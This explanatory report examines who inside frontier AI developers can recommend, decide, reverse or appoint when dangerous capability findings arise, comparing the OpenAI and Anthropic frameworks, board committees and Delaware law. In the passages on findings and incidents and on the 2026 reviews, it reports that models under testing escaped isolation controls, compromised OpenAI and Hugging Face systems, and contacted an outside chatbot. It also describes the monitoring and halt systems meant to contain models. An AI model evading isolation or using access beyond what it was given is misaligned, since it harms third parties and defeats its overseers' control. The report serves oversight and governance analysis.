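# Who inside a frontier AI developer acts on dangerous capability findings

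## Findings, recipients and the powers they hold

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Before they release a model outside the company (a launch), they test it for abilities that could contribute to severe harm, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or break into computer systems. A dangerous capability finding, or finding, is a test result or expert judgment that a model has such an ability, or that nobody can rule it out. Its recipients are the people and bodies inside the company who receive it. Some recipients can stop the launch, while others can only advise. Many developers describe these roles in a safety framework, a published policy on how they test for dangerous capabilities and respond to them.

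### Tests, thresholds and safeguards

The cheapest dangerous capability test is a multiple-choice exam on a hazardous subject. If the model does well, harder tests follow. Anthropic (2023) described this order in the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The most expensive tests need people. Specialists may spend dozens of hours trying to get hazardous help out of the model, which is called red-teaming. Researchers may instead run a controlled experiment in which they split volunteers of similar skill into two groups, give one group the model and measure how much further that group gets.

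A low score is harder to interpret than a high one, because the model may lack the ability or the testers may have failed to draw it out. Models that refuse dangerous requests may also refuse test questions they could answer. For this reason OpenAI (2023), in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, planned to test copies that it had trained for the misuse in question, without protections. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, treats the results of a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use. OpenAI has accordingly counted some models as dangerous without direct evidence that they were, because it could not rule the danger out.

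A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, defined in advance, at which the developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards. A model reaches one of OpenAI's thresholds if it gives people with only basic technical training meaningful help, beyond the tools available in 2021, toward creating a known biological or chemical threat. No test measures that directly, so somebody has to judge from proxy test scores whether the model has reached the threshold, and two people could honestly disagree about the same results.

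Developers can leave room for error by designing tests that a model will trigger before it becomes dangerous. Under its 2023 policy, Anthropic aimed for a sixfold margin in "effective compute" (computing power, adjusted for better training methods) between the point where a model triggered a test and the point where it became dangerous. The policy scheduled tests at every fourfold increase, so a model in training should not have been able to cross the whole margin between one test and the next.

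A safeguard is any measure that lowers the chance of harm from a capable model. Encryption and access controls protect the model's files from theft. Refusals, automated monitoring and limits on who may have an account restrict what users can do. The risk that remains is called residual risk, and a finding usually leads to debate about whether it is low enough. Some developers also consider marginal risk, which is the risk a launch adds to what other developers' models already create. Anthropic rejected that comparison in 2023, arguing that another company's dangerous model does not make its own acceptable.

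### Findings and incidents

Unlike a finding, an incident is something a model actually did. Two events at OpenAI in 2026 show the difference. In September the company announced a finding in *Path to Astra*, which reported that its model Astra had met its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Given suitable tools and access, Astra can discover previously unknown flaws in a wide range of hardened systems and work out how to attack them, without a human directing each step. *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes an incident from earlier in the year, in which OpenAI models undergoing cybersecurity tests circumvented the controls meant to isolate them and compromised both the company's own research infrastructure and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This counts as an incident even though it happened during testing.

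OpenAI handles incidents under a separate response plan. Staff grade the severity, contain the damage, look for the cause and check whether the law requires a report to the authorities. In an incident, harm is already under way or close, and few people would argue for doing nothing. Acting on a finding before launch is harder, because somebody has to hold back a finished product over a harm that may never come. OpenAI also lists investigations of serious incidents among the evidence for its risk assessments.

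### One finding on its way up

In a hypothetical case, a developer plans to release a model in three weeks. Its test team recruits 40 volunteers with basic training in biology and gives them planning exercises. Half work with a copy of the model that no longer refuses requests. They complete 60 percent of the steps on average, and the other half complete 35 percent. The developer's threshold is "meaningful help to novices", with no percentage specified. The team concludes that it cannot rule out that the model has crossed the threshold, and writes a forty-page report.

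The report goes to an internal advisory group of senior staff from security, law, policy and research. The group asks whether the volunteers resemble real attackers and wants the exercise repeated with the planned safeguards switched on. The gap narrows in the repeat, but three volunteers get around the filter. The group recommends a six-week delay to build a better one. Some developers also put one executive in charge of the safety framework, and that executive gives separate advice or shares the decision.

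The chief executive reads a two-page memo. A competitor launched last week, and a large customer is waiting. The chief executive overrides the group and decides to launch on time with the existing filter, closer monitoring and no access for new accounts in the first month. A reasonable person might make this judgment about residual risk.

A committee of three directors gets the memo and is told the decision. The committee can ask questions, but its other powers depend on what the full board has delegated to it. If it takes the matter to the full board, the directors, most of whom have other jobs, can overturn the decision or let it stand. The shareholders, or at some companies trustees who hold special shares, choose the directors and may first hear of the finding when the developer publishes its test results at launch.

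A developer's own staff may start using a model weeks before its external release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, treats this internal use as a separate stage from external release. A developer that applies safeguards only at launch can leave internal use uncovered.

### Four powers

The recipients hold four kinds of authority. One is the power to recommend, which means giving advice that the decision-maker may reject. OpenAI's 2023 framework is unusually explicit about the limits of this power. The Safety Advisory Group, a body of OpenAI staff, sent its recommendations to the company's leadership, but leadership could also decide without the group's participation, so the group could not delay a launch by withholding its view. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute was still urging OpenAI, in the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, to remove leadership's ability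 to override the group.

Developers give the final launch decision to different people or bodies, and job titles are a poor guide to who holds it. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), in which the testing organization METR compares twelve frameworks, quotes several arrangements. At Cohere, the chief executive delegates to the chief scientist the final decision on whether a product is safe. At Naver, that decision belongs to the board or its risk management committee, and at Microsoft, to the executives responsible for AI governance. A chief scientist with serious doubts can therefore block a launch at Cohere, but might only be able to advise against it elsewhere.

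The power to reverse is the power to overturn somebody else's decision. OpenAI's 2023 framework gave it to the board, which could also order a different course. This power differs from the power to decide in what happens when its holder does nothing. A model stays unreleased if the decision-maker does not act, but an approved release goes ahead unless the body that can reverse it steps in. A power to intervene is more useful before launch than afterward, because a developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers but cannot recall files that others have downloaded. OpenAI (2025) described its board's Safety and Security Committee as having the authority to delay a release until safety concerns are resolved.

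The last power is the power to appoint, which means choosing or removing the people who decide. Delaware Litigation's *Chancery Invalidates Attempt of Majority Stockholder to Appoint Officers* (2015) reports a case in which a court rejected a majority shareholder's attempt to appoint a company's officers directly. The shareholder's votes gave it a say over the board, but did not let it bypass the board to choose management. Similarly, trustees who elect a developer's directors cannot cancel a launch themselves. People who receive advice can also appoint their advisers, as OpenAI's leadership did in 2023 when it chose the members and chair of the advisory group.

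The usual distribution looks like this, though individual developers depart from it:

| Recipient | Recommend | Decide | Reverse | Appoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test team | Yes | No | No | No |
| Internal advisory group | Yes | No | No | No |
| Executive in charge of the safety framework | Yes | Sometimes, with the chief executive | No | No |
| Chief executive | Not needed | Yes, or names someone who does | Own and subordinates' decisions | Advisory group and senior staff |
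| Board committee | Yes, to the full board | Rarely | Only if the board delegates it | Rarely |
| Full board | Not needed | If it reserves the decision for itself | Yes | Chief executive |
| Shareholders or trustees | Informally | No | No | Directors |

### The company rules underneath

A safety framework is a company's own policy, but the powers of directors and shareholders come from company law, which for many large American companies, including Anthropic, is Delaware's. Under the Delaware Code's *Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers*, the board manages the company or directs those who do, unless the charter provides otherwise. Directors may delegate most of their powers to a committee, so a committee of three can hold the full board's authority over a launch. The bylaws or the board determine how the company chooses its officers and how long they serve. In practice, the board hires the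 chief executive and can dismiss one who ignores it.

Shareholders elect the directors, normally for one-year terms, as the Delaware Court of Chancery noted in *Roven v. Cotter*. Shareholders with a majority of the votes can usually remove a director at any time without cause, but directors who serve staggered terms have more protection. Shareholders do not run the business, as the online law textbook Open Casebook points out. A charter can also reserve some board seats for the holders of one class of shares, and only those holders can then remove the directors in those seats without cause. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, gets its power over the board through a special class of this kind.

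The law fully protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers and employees. A director who approves a launch because of a reassuring memo is therefore fairly safe from legal blame, even if the longer report behind the memo was alarming.

Directors of an ordinary Delaware company must seek long-term value for the shareholders, and they may consider other people's interests only as a means to that end. They may still delay a dangerous launch, since a catastrophe would also hurt the share price, but they have to justify the delay by its benefit to shareholders. The Delaware Code's *Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations* requires directors of a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose in its charter, to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the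 stated public benefit.

A Delaware court tested that rule in July 2026. MPower Financing, a public benefit corporation that lends to international students, had accepted a rescue that raised two lenders' combined stake from about 25 percent to nearly 85 percent. Other shareholders sued, arguing that the directors should have held out for the most valuable deal. Directors who sell control of an ordinary company must seek the best value for shareholders. The court held that this duty does not bind directors of a public benefit corporation and dismissed the case. The law firm Wachtell Lipton (2026) welcomed the result as confirming substantial protection for such directors.

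*Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026) explains that the protection covers any informed and disinterested decision, unless no person of sound judgment would approve it. A board that delays a launch on safety grounds would very likely qualify, and so would many boards that let the launch go ahead. Public benefit status puts little pressure on a board to be cautious, because the directors owe no duty under these provisions to the people a model might harm, and only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing. Those shareholders must together hold at least 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less.

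### History: the first frameworks, 2023

Anthropic published the first safety framework on September 19, 2023. It created the role of Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member who would make sure the company followed the policy and report quarterly to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company also promised to share test results promptly with both. OpenAI followed on December 18 with a fuller chain of responsibility, in which a test team would report monthly, an advisory group would make recommendations, the chief executive or a delegate would make decisions, and the board could reverse them. By December 2025 METR counted twelve published frameworks, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union had built on them, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

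Neither 2023 text is still in force. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place, arguing that some promises make sense only if competitors match them. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* kept the advisory group and leadership's right to reject its recommendations. By August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the framework, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its test team in July, but OpenAI replied that the team remains, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026).

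### Questions to ask of any developer

1. Who makes the launch decision, and whose advice can that person reject?
2. Can the board reverse the decision, and would it hear of the finding in time?
3. Who can replace the directors, and how quickly?
4. What did the developer choose to test, and did the decision-maker have reasons to prefer not knowing?
5. How much of the test team's doubt survived in the summary that the decision-maker read?
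6. If the decision-maker ignores the finding, what can staff, auditors and regulators do?
7. Has a finding ever delayed, changed or stopped one of this developer's launches?

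## Who makes the launch decision: chief executives, scaling officers and advisory groups

### Finding the decider in a safety framework

Only a few sentences of a safety framework specify who may launch a model. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, they take up one page out of 21, in an appendix. The company's leadership makes the final decision, based on recommendations from its Safety Advisory Group. The main text can give the impression that the group decides, because OpenAI writes in the introduction that the group "oversees" the framework and later lists three "decision points" for it. At those points, the group makes a recommendation or requests more testing.

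The verbs in a developer's framework are a better guide to who makes the launch decision than job titles are. Someone who reviews, assesses, oversees or advises usually cannot stop a launch. The decider is whoever approves the launch, makes the "final" or "ultimate" determination, or accepts the residual risk. Accepting residual risk is the clearest sign, because it means taking responsibility for a launch that might still do harm. The decider's freedom depends on whether anyone else has to agree, who appoints the advisers, and who can amend the framework, since a chief executive who can rewrite the rules a week before a launch is not much constrained by them.

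According to *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), new legislation increasingly treats these frameworks as a way to hold companies to account, so it matters what each company has committed to. The study scores twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Risk governance, which includes who makes decisions, is one of the four areas it assesses.

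### OpenAI: the group advises and the chief executive decides

Under the April 2025 framework, a model passes through four steps on its way to launch.

1. Somebody has to establish that the framework applies. It covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release. It also covers AI agents that substantially advance the frontier, even if only staff will use them, and major changes to an existing model, such as publishing its files. The Safety Advisory Group settles unclear cases.
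2. The model takes a set of automated tests, and the results go to the group in a report. The group can conclude that the model has crossed a capability threshold, conclude that it has not, or ask for a deeper investigation with human experts.
3. If the model has crossed a threshold, the group receives a second report, on safeguards. It can recommend the launch, ask for more evidence that the safeguards work, or find them inadequate and propose changes or different launch conditions.
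4. "OpenAI Leadership", which means the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates, makes the go/no-go decision and accepts any residual risk.

The group has more authority early in this process than late. It approves the threat models (accounts of how a model could lead to severe harm) behind the tests and makes the final ruling on whether the framework covers unclear cases, but at the last step it can only advise. OpenAI also asks it to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible", which steers it toward recommending conditions and extra safeguards rather than advising against a launch. That instruction is reasonable if most problems have a narrow fix, but less helpful when the group thinks a launch should wait three months.

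Much can depend on how a company classifies its own model. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without the usual safety report, on the grounds that it was not a frontier model. That decision was about publishing a report, and it does not imply that the model was dangerous.

OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms, which it may renew, and chooses the chair, who makes any final decisions the group needs. OpenAI expects the chair to rotate and argues that annual terms bring in fresh perspectives while reappointment preserves experience. A group that never changed could become stale, and a chief executive is more likely to listen to people whose judgment he or she already trusts. But a member who gives unwelcome advice can also be out of the group within a year without anybody having to dismiss them. And a chief executive who wants a favorable recommendation does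 not need to persuade a majority, because the chair can make the final decision.

The framework does not name the group's members. Sandhini Agarwal, who had been at OpenAI for five years, chaired the group in April 2025, according to *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, an article published that month in the newsletter Obsolete. A company spokesperson said that Agarwal had led the group for two months and was "functionally heading up all of the governance work", including decisions about which safeguards a model needed.

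The advisory group had recently gained importance because OpenAI had reorganized the people around it. Aleksander Mądry, the first head of the Preparedness team, which runs the tests, moved to other work in July 2024. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over and stepped down about eight months later. OpenAI announced neither change, and Candela's became known through a LinkedIn post. The spokesperson told Obsolete that the company had consolidated all governance under the advisory group and spread the preparedness work across several teams. In the opinion of one anonymous former senior employee, Mądry was at one point the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all". The turnover alone would make it hard for an outsider to tell who was responsible for a given finding.

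### Limits on what OpenAI's leadership can accept

On paper, the framework limits the risk that the chief executive can accept. A model reaches the High capability threshold if it significantly increases an existing danger, and the Critical threshold if it could create an unprecedented kind of danger. OpenAI promises not to launch a High model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. For a Critical model, it promises to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that are good enough.

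These commitments are real, but the chief executive or a delegate also decides whether OpenAI has met them. The framework sets no numerical threshold for "sufficiently". If the advisory group finds the safeguards inadequate and leadership finds them adequate, leadership's view prevails inside the company, and the launch complies with the framework as leadership interprets it.

Under a separate provision, OpenAI may lower its own requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and stay more protective than the other developer. Leadership does not, however, have to announce when it rejects the advisory group's recommendation. OpenAI does promise to publish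 its reasoning for major launches, and employees may request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with some limits for sensitive information. An override would therefore leave some evidence, though outsiders might not recognize it.

OpenAI added written justifications in its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, which it wrote to comply with Californian and European rules. For each model the framework covers, OpenAI documents why it considers the risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions could undermine that judgment. The justifications draw on recommendations from the Safety Advisory Group and, where available and appropriate, advice from outside experts. The 2026 framework refers readers to Appendix B of the older framework for who makes the decision.

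Leadership can also amend the Preparedness Framework. The advisory group reviews each proposed amendment and makes a recommendation, which then goes through the same process as a launch, so the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision among the company's staff.

### The 2026 rewrite and the reviews between stages

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would rewrite its Preparedness Framework. Constantin reported the company's reason, which was that most of the framework dates to December 2023 and no longer fits the systems it is building. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level, but it announced the rewrite after concluding that Astra might already have reached that level.

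OpenAI kept using the old framework while it worked on the new one, and classified Astra under the old one on September 1. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 28, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) run continues, and describes the framework that would codify this requirement as still in progress. Appendix B is therefore the best guide to how OpenAI decided on launches through the autumn of 2026, though the new framework may have replaced it for later launches.

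On November 18 OpenAI described a new review process that divides a model's life into research, internal use and external release, and requires a safety review of the model and its safeguards before each move to the next stage. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, gives a detailed account.

During research, OpenAI keeps the model in an environment cut off from the internet. It relies mainly on this isolation and on monitoring, because it does not yet trust a model's training to prevent harm. When staff start using the model for ordinary work, it can reach the internet and the company's internal messages, source code and parts of its infrastructure. OpenAI regards this as a large change in risk, and the model must first pass tests of whether it behaves as intended and whether monitors can follow what it is doing. External release involves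 further evaluations and, for the most capable models, testing by outsiders and a second review of any alerts from the internal stage.

The reviews give OpenAI more chances to say no, and earlier ones. It is easier to ask for a delay before internal use, when fewer people have made plans around the model, than three weeks before launch with a customer waiting. But the reviews do not obviously give a new person the power to refuse. According to 日本時事新聞, the Safety Advisory Group *may* check the decisions at each stage, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees them. Because the advisory group's check is optional, it can be skipped when time is short.

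The group can only advise on whether to launch a model, but it settles disagreements about whether to disclose a safety incident to the public. Any employee can propose that OpenAI disclose an incident.

OpenAI has also replaced some individual decisions with rules. The model that broke into Hugging Face was running without monitoring because, as chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explained in Constantin's report, the company had underestimated what it could do. OpenAI now requires monitoring during reinforcement learning for all models above a set capability level, although this adds about 20 percent to the computing cost. Such a rule protects against someone misjudging a particular model, provided the level is sensible.

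It also matters who can stop a model that is already running. In September, an agent in training found a gap in its isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later. Staff stopped the job after about two and a half hours. OpenAI has since described a central control system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, regardless of what the researchers' own programs are doing. With a technical delay that short, most of the remaining delay comes from how long someone takes to give the order.

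### Anthropic: a chief executive and a scaling officer

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in May 2025, gave launch decisions to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. Staff compiled a report on the model's capabilities, argued that it was still well below the relevant threshold, and recommended what to do. The two executives then made what Anthropic called the "ultimate determination" on whether the argument was good enough, and decided any questions about the launch. If a model needed stronger safeguards, they also judged a second report on whether those safeguards were in place.

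They would usually ask for comments from inside and outside the company after reaching a conclusion, to improve the method next time. For high-stakes issues, Anthropic expected them to ask beforehand. If they decided to go ahead, they had to share the decision, the report and the comments with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before doing so.

The officer had several powers that did not depend on the chief executive:

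- to order a full round of testing when the usual triggers had not called for one
- to restrict further training of a model that was only just below a threshold
- to make judgment calls about what the policy meant and how it applied

The officer also reviewed major contracts for consistency with the policy and checked whether the work had enough resources. If a breach posed a material risk, the officer had to notify the board promptly.

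The policy seems to have given the officer a veto, since the officer and the chief executive made the determination together and the officer's listed duties included "approving relevant model training or deployment decisions". But the steps for reaching a decision included no way to break a tie. If the chief executive wanted to launch and the officer did not, the officer could at least tell the board that a launch without approval would breach the policy.

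A refusal would not have stopped the launch straight away. Under the policy, unless those who wanted to treat the model as safe could show that it was well below the threshold, Anthropic would treat the model as having crossed it and apply stricter safeguards known as ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). If those were not ready, the chief executive and the officer could approve interim measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as blocking some of the model's responses. Anthropic would withdraw the model and replace it with a less capable one only if those measures failed too. The company expected this to be rare.

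Anthropic's version 2 was clearly stronger than OpenAI's framework on policy changes, because the officer proposed them to the board of directors, whereas at OpenAI proposed changes go to the chief executive or a delegate. But it was awkward that the same officer interpreted the policy, approved launches under it and received staff reports of possible breaches. An employee who thought the officer had wrongly approved a launch would need some way to report it to someone else.

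The policy defined the officer as "a designated member of staff". That could be a full-time safety official or a senior executive who helped to build the model and owns a large stake in the company, and both would have the same formal powers. The executive might have more influence with the chief executive and understand the model better, but would also be judging his or her own work and would lose money if a delay hurt the company. It is therefore worth checking the officer's other posts and shareholdings as well as the job description.

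### The commitment to pause

Anthropic released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on February 24, 2026. Williams and Freund, writing for the research organization GovAI, say that, as before, the Responsible Scaling Officer oversees compliance, staff can report possible violations anonymously, and a third party checks once a year whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures.

Version 3.0 removed Anthropic's commitment to pause, which was the change that drew most attention. Anthropic had previously described the policy as a promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels, so it would have had to stop if it could not build the safeguards in time. Anthropic still commits to keeping at least its ASL-3 protections on models that reach its chemical and biological thresholds, whatever competitors do.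 But some of the more demanding measures, such as security strong enough to stop a state from stealing a model, are now recommendations for the whole industry.

Anthropic's main reason is that the level of danger depends on all frontier developers. If it stopped while others carried on, less careful companies could take the lead, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the field. A pause might then leave the world no safer, or even less safe. (The company also argued that the old thresholds created bad incentives for the people declaring them.)

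The old promise had never been absolute. The first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. Version 2 widened the exception, letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then also invest in persuading the US government to regulate. The exception was in a footnote, and many readers thought the commitment was binding. Williams and Freund criticize Anthropic for not correcting them.

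Their larger objection is that Anthropic is now more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a public promise to pause would have brought scrutiny and perhaps regulation. Keeping it would have required a sacrifice, which would have made it a believable sign that the danger was serious and might have pushed governments or competitors to act. The new policy replaces the promise with regular Risk Reports, in which Anthropic assesses the overall risk and explains its decisions to proceed. If Anthropic admitted in a report that the risk was too high but launched the model anyway, that would not have the same effect.

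Even so, Williams and Freund ended up more positive about version 3.0 than they had been at first. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. They reasoned that it could keep its promise to do so and fall behind, keep the promise and invoke the exception when the time came, or drop the promise and explain why. They preferred the last option because they thought it was the most honest. They also valued the Risk Reports, which cover some models that only staff use.

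Much of this dispute depends on what others would have done during a pause. If competitors would have released similar models within weeks, stopping would have required a large sacrifice for little added safety. A pause by a leading developer could have had a far greater benefit than a few weeks' delay if it had alarmed governments into imposing a common rule. Nobody has tested which would happen. Anthropic's argument is plausible, but any developer under commercial pressure would find it convenient, and a company that accepts it can apply it to almost any launch.

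The removal also weakened the Responsible Scaling Officer, though the post remains. Under version 2.2, an officer who objected to a launch could cite a written rule requiring the company to stop, but now the officer has to persuade the chief executive that stopping is wise. Williams and Freund add that it is unclear whether Anthropic would pause even if it could not meet the commitments it has retained.

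Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy requires both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve the Risk Report if the company decides to proceed partly because of marginal risk, on the reasoning that other developers' models already create much of the danger. In 2023 Anthropic rejected that reasoning except in an extreme emergency. Williams and Freund would go further and require board approval before the launch of any model above a certain level of capability, which they consider a fairly light commitment. Anthropic has revised the policy several times since version 3.0, so the version that governs a launch depends on the launch date.

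### Deciders compared

Other developers give the final decision to different people or bodies. The entries below for Cohere, Naver and Microsoft are based on the arrangements quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. "Adviser or second approver" means a person or body, other than the main decider, with a formal role in the launch decision.

| Developer | Who decides | Adviser or second approver | Who appoints the adviser or second approver | Does that person's refusal stop the launch? |
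|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (framework of April 2025) | Chief executive or a delegate | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate | No |
| Anthropic (version 2.2, 2025) | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer together | Responsible Scaling Officer | The company, from its own staff | Yes on a natural reading, unless stronger safeguards resolve the objection |
| Anthropic (version 3.0, 2026), if the case rests partly on marginal risk | Anthropic, with an approved Risk Report | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | Outside management's control, for the most part | Yes, unless Anthropic can justify the launch without that argument |
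| Cohere | Chief scientist, for the decision on whether a product is safe | | | |
| Naver | Board or its risk management committee | | | |
| Microsoft | Executives responsible for AI governance | | | |

Cohere's chief scientist can refuse to call the product safe, but holds that authority by delegation from the chief executive, who would normally be able to take it back. At Naver, a launch must be approved at board level, which is slower than leaving the decision to an executive but doesn't rely on directors stepping in to stop it.

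A reader can fill in the same columns for any other developer from its current framework. If the framework assigns the decision only to "leadership" or "the appropriate governance body", that is also informative, because outsiders could not tell afterward whether the right person had approved the launch.

### One accountable executive, or a second person with a veto

A serious argument for OpenAI's design is that when one person decides, everybody knows whom to blame. The board can question the chief executive about a bad launch and dismiss them if the answers are poor, whereas two people who decide together can each claim to have relied on the other. A single decision-maker is also faster. If an advisory group could block a launch by failing to meet, it would hold a power that nobody had deliberately given it. OpenAI uses the word "filibuster" for such blocking and rules it out.

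An officer who holds a veto and whose only job is to prevent harm gets the blame if a launch goes wrong, but little credit if it helps millions of people. The officer might therefore hold back too many harmless models. The chief executive might also become less careful, expecting the officer to catch any mistakes.

The chief executive answers to customers, investors and staff who want the product released. A second person can catch errors caused by this pressure, but how many they catch depends on how independently they judge.

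In a made-up example, a developer considers 1,000 launches, 50 of which are dangerous enough that it should hold them back. The chief executive, deciding alone, mistakenly approves 30 percent of the dangerous ones, so 15 go ahead. An officer with a veto would mistakenly approve 20 percent. If the two make their mistakes independently, both approve a dangerous launch with probability 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, so the veto stops 12 of the 15 and only 3 go ahead.

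But if both read the same reassuring memo, they will tend to be wrong about the same models. In the extreme case, the chief executive has also approved every dangerous launch that the officer would approve. Then 10 of the 15 dangerous launches approved by the chief executive go ahead, and the veto stops 5. An officer who always gives way when the chief executive insists stops none. The veto's value therefore depends on how likely the officer is to approve a dangerous launch that the chief executive has already approved, which can be far higher than the officer's general error rate.

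The veto also delays some safe launches. If the chief executive wrongly holds back 5 percent of the 950 safe launches and the officer wrongly blocks 10 percent of the rest, the veto adds about 90 delays. An independent officer causes seven to eight needless delays for each dangerous launch stopped, compared with about 18 for an officer who makes the same mistakes as the chief executive.

Whether the veto is worth having depends on the stakes. If a dangerous launch has a 1 percent chance of causing $200 billion in damage, the expected loss is $2 billion. In that case, the independent veto is worth having if a needless delay costs less than about $270 million, and the less independent one if it costs less than about $110 million. A few weeks' delay to a minor product would cost less than either figure, but delaying a flagship model at a large developer could cost more. The calculation leaves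 out deaths, which would strengthen the case for the veto, and the good that a delayed model might have done, which would weaken it.

So a veto is worth having mainly where the potential harm is very large and the officer judges independently. Requiring two signatures makes little sense for every minor update, but it makes more sense for models that have crossed a capability threshold, or when nobody can rule out that they have.

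Speed matters a great deal when a model is already causing trouble and somebody has to withdraw it, but less before a launch, when waiting a few days usually does no harm beyond costing money. A developer could require two people to approve a launch and still let either of them stop one. It could also let an advisory group delay a launch for a fixed period, say two weeks, after which the chief executive could overrule the group in writing. The group would have time to take its objection to the board but could not block the launch indefinitely. This would also preserve most of the clear responsibility that OpenAI's arrangement provides, because one person would sign the written decision.

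### Signs of a weak arrangement

Outsiders can see some warning signs. One is that the person who makes the launch decision also appoints the adviser, especially for short terms. Another is that the developer does not name the members of its advisory group. Outsiders then cannot check whether any member understands biological weapons or how many work on the product under review, and they will not notice when a persistent critic leaves. A developer may have good reasons to keep some names private, since people who know about dangerous capabilities can become targets, but it could still publish the number of members and their roles.

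If a framework lets "the chief executive or a designee" make launch decisions, it is worth asking who made each one, because the framework does not show whether it was the chief executive or a product executive with a revenue target. Optional reviews have a similar weakness. If a group "may" examine a decision, its silence could mean that it was satisfied or that nobody asked it to review the decision.

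Frequent or unannounced changes among the people who handle findings also matter, as with the two heads of OpenAI's Preparedness team. An official two months into the job has had little time to build the standing needed to tell a chief executive that a launch should wait. Reorganizations are common in fast-growing companies, however, and a new structure can be better than the old one.

A veto is insecure if the chief executive can dismiss or reassign the officer who holds it, or leave that officer out of the next meeting. The officer may still refuse to approve a launch, and may even prevail, but would need to know that the board would hear of the refusal and be willing to act on it.

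## Whether the board can reverse the decision

Company law almost always lets a board of directors overrule the chief executive. To do so in the last weeks before a launch, the directors must know the launch is coming. They also need an account of the finding that does not come only from the executive whose decision they are reviewing, and time to read it, ask questions and meet. Enough of them must then be willing to cast an unpopular vote.

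A board must succeed at every one of these steps to stop a dangerous launch, so the chances multiply. Suppose a board certainly has the legal power to stop a launch. It has an 80 percent chance of hearing about the finding in time, a 70 percent chance of then understanding how serious it is, an 80 percent chance of meeting before the launch date and a 50 percent chance of voting to stop. It would stop about 22 percent of dangerous launches (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.5). These figures are invented, but stronger legal wording would add nothing in any case like this one, where the legal power is already certain. Raising the chance of a vote to stop from 50 to 75 percent would bring the total to about 34 percent.

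The calculation changes if management needs the board's approval to launch, because the model then stays unreleased if the board hears nothing or cannot meet. The board fails to stop a dangerous launch only if it doesn't understand the finding or isn't willing to act on it, so it stops 0.7 × 0.5, or 35 percent, of dangerous launches. Management also has a reason to brief the directors early, because it can't launch until they approve. However, a slow board also delays harmless models.

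### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board formed its Safety and Security Committee on May 28, 2024, when the company had just begun training its next frontier model. Bret Taylor chaired the committee and led it with fellow directors Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman, the chief executive (OpenAI, 2024). The other five members were senior employees, including the chief scientist and the heads of preparedness and security. The committee's first task was a 90-day review of the company's safety processes. Because six of the nine original members were Altman or people who worked under him, and the committee could only make recommendations to the full board, it would have been a very weak check on a launch that Altman wanted.

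Paul Nakasone, a retired Army general who had led US Cyber Command, joined OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee in June 2024. Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, joined both the committee and the board in August (OpenAI, 2024).

The review led to an independent oversight committee, which OpenAI announced on September 16 in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). Kolter was chair, and the other members were D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman. Altman left the committee, as the news agency UNB later reported. Company leadership would brief the committee on safety tests for major releases. "Along with the full board", the committee would oversee launches and could delay a release until safety concerns were addressed. It had already reviewed the test results for o1, which OpenAI launched that month.

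The words "along with the full board" left some doubt about whether four directors could delay a launch on their own. Agreements that OpenAI made a year later largely removed that doubt.

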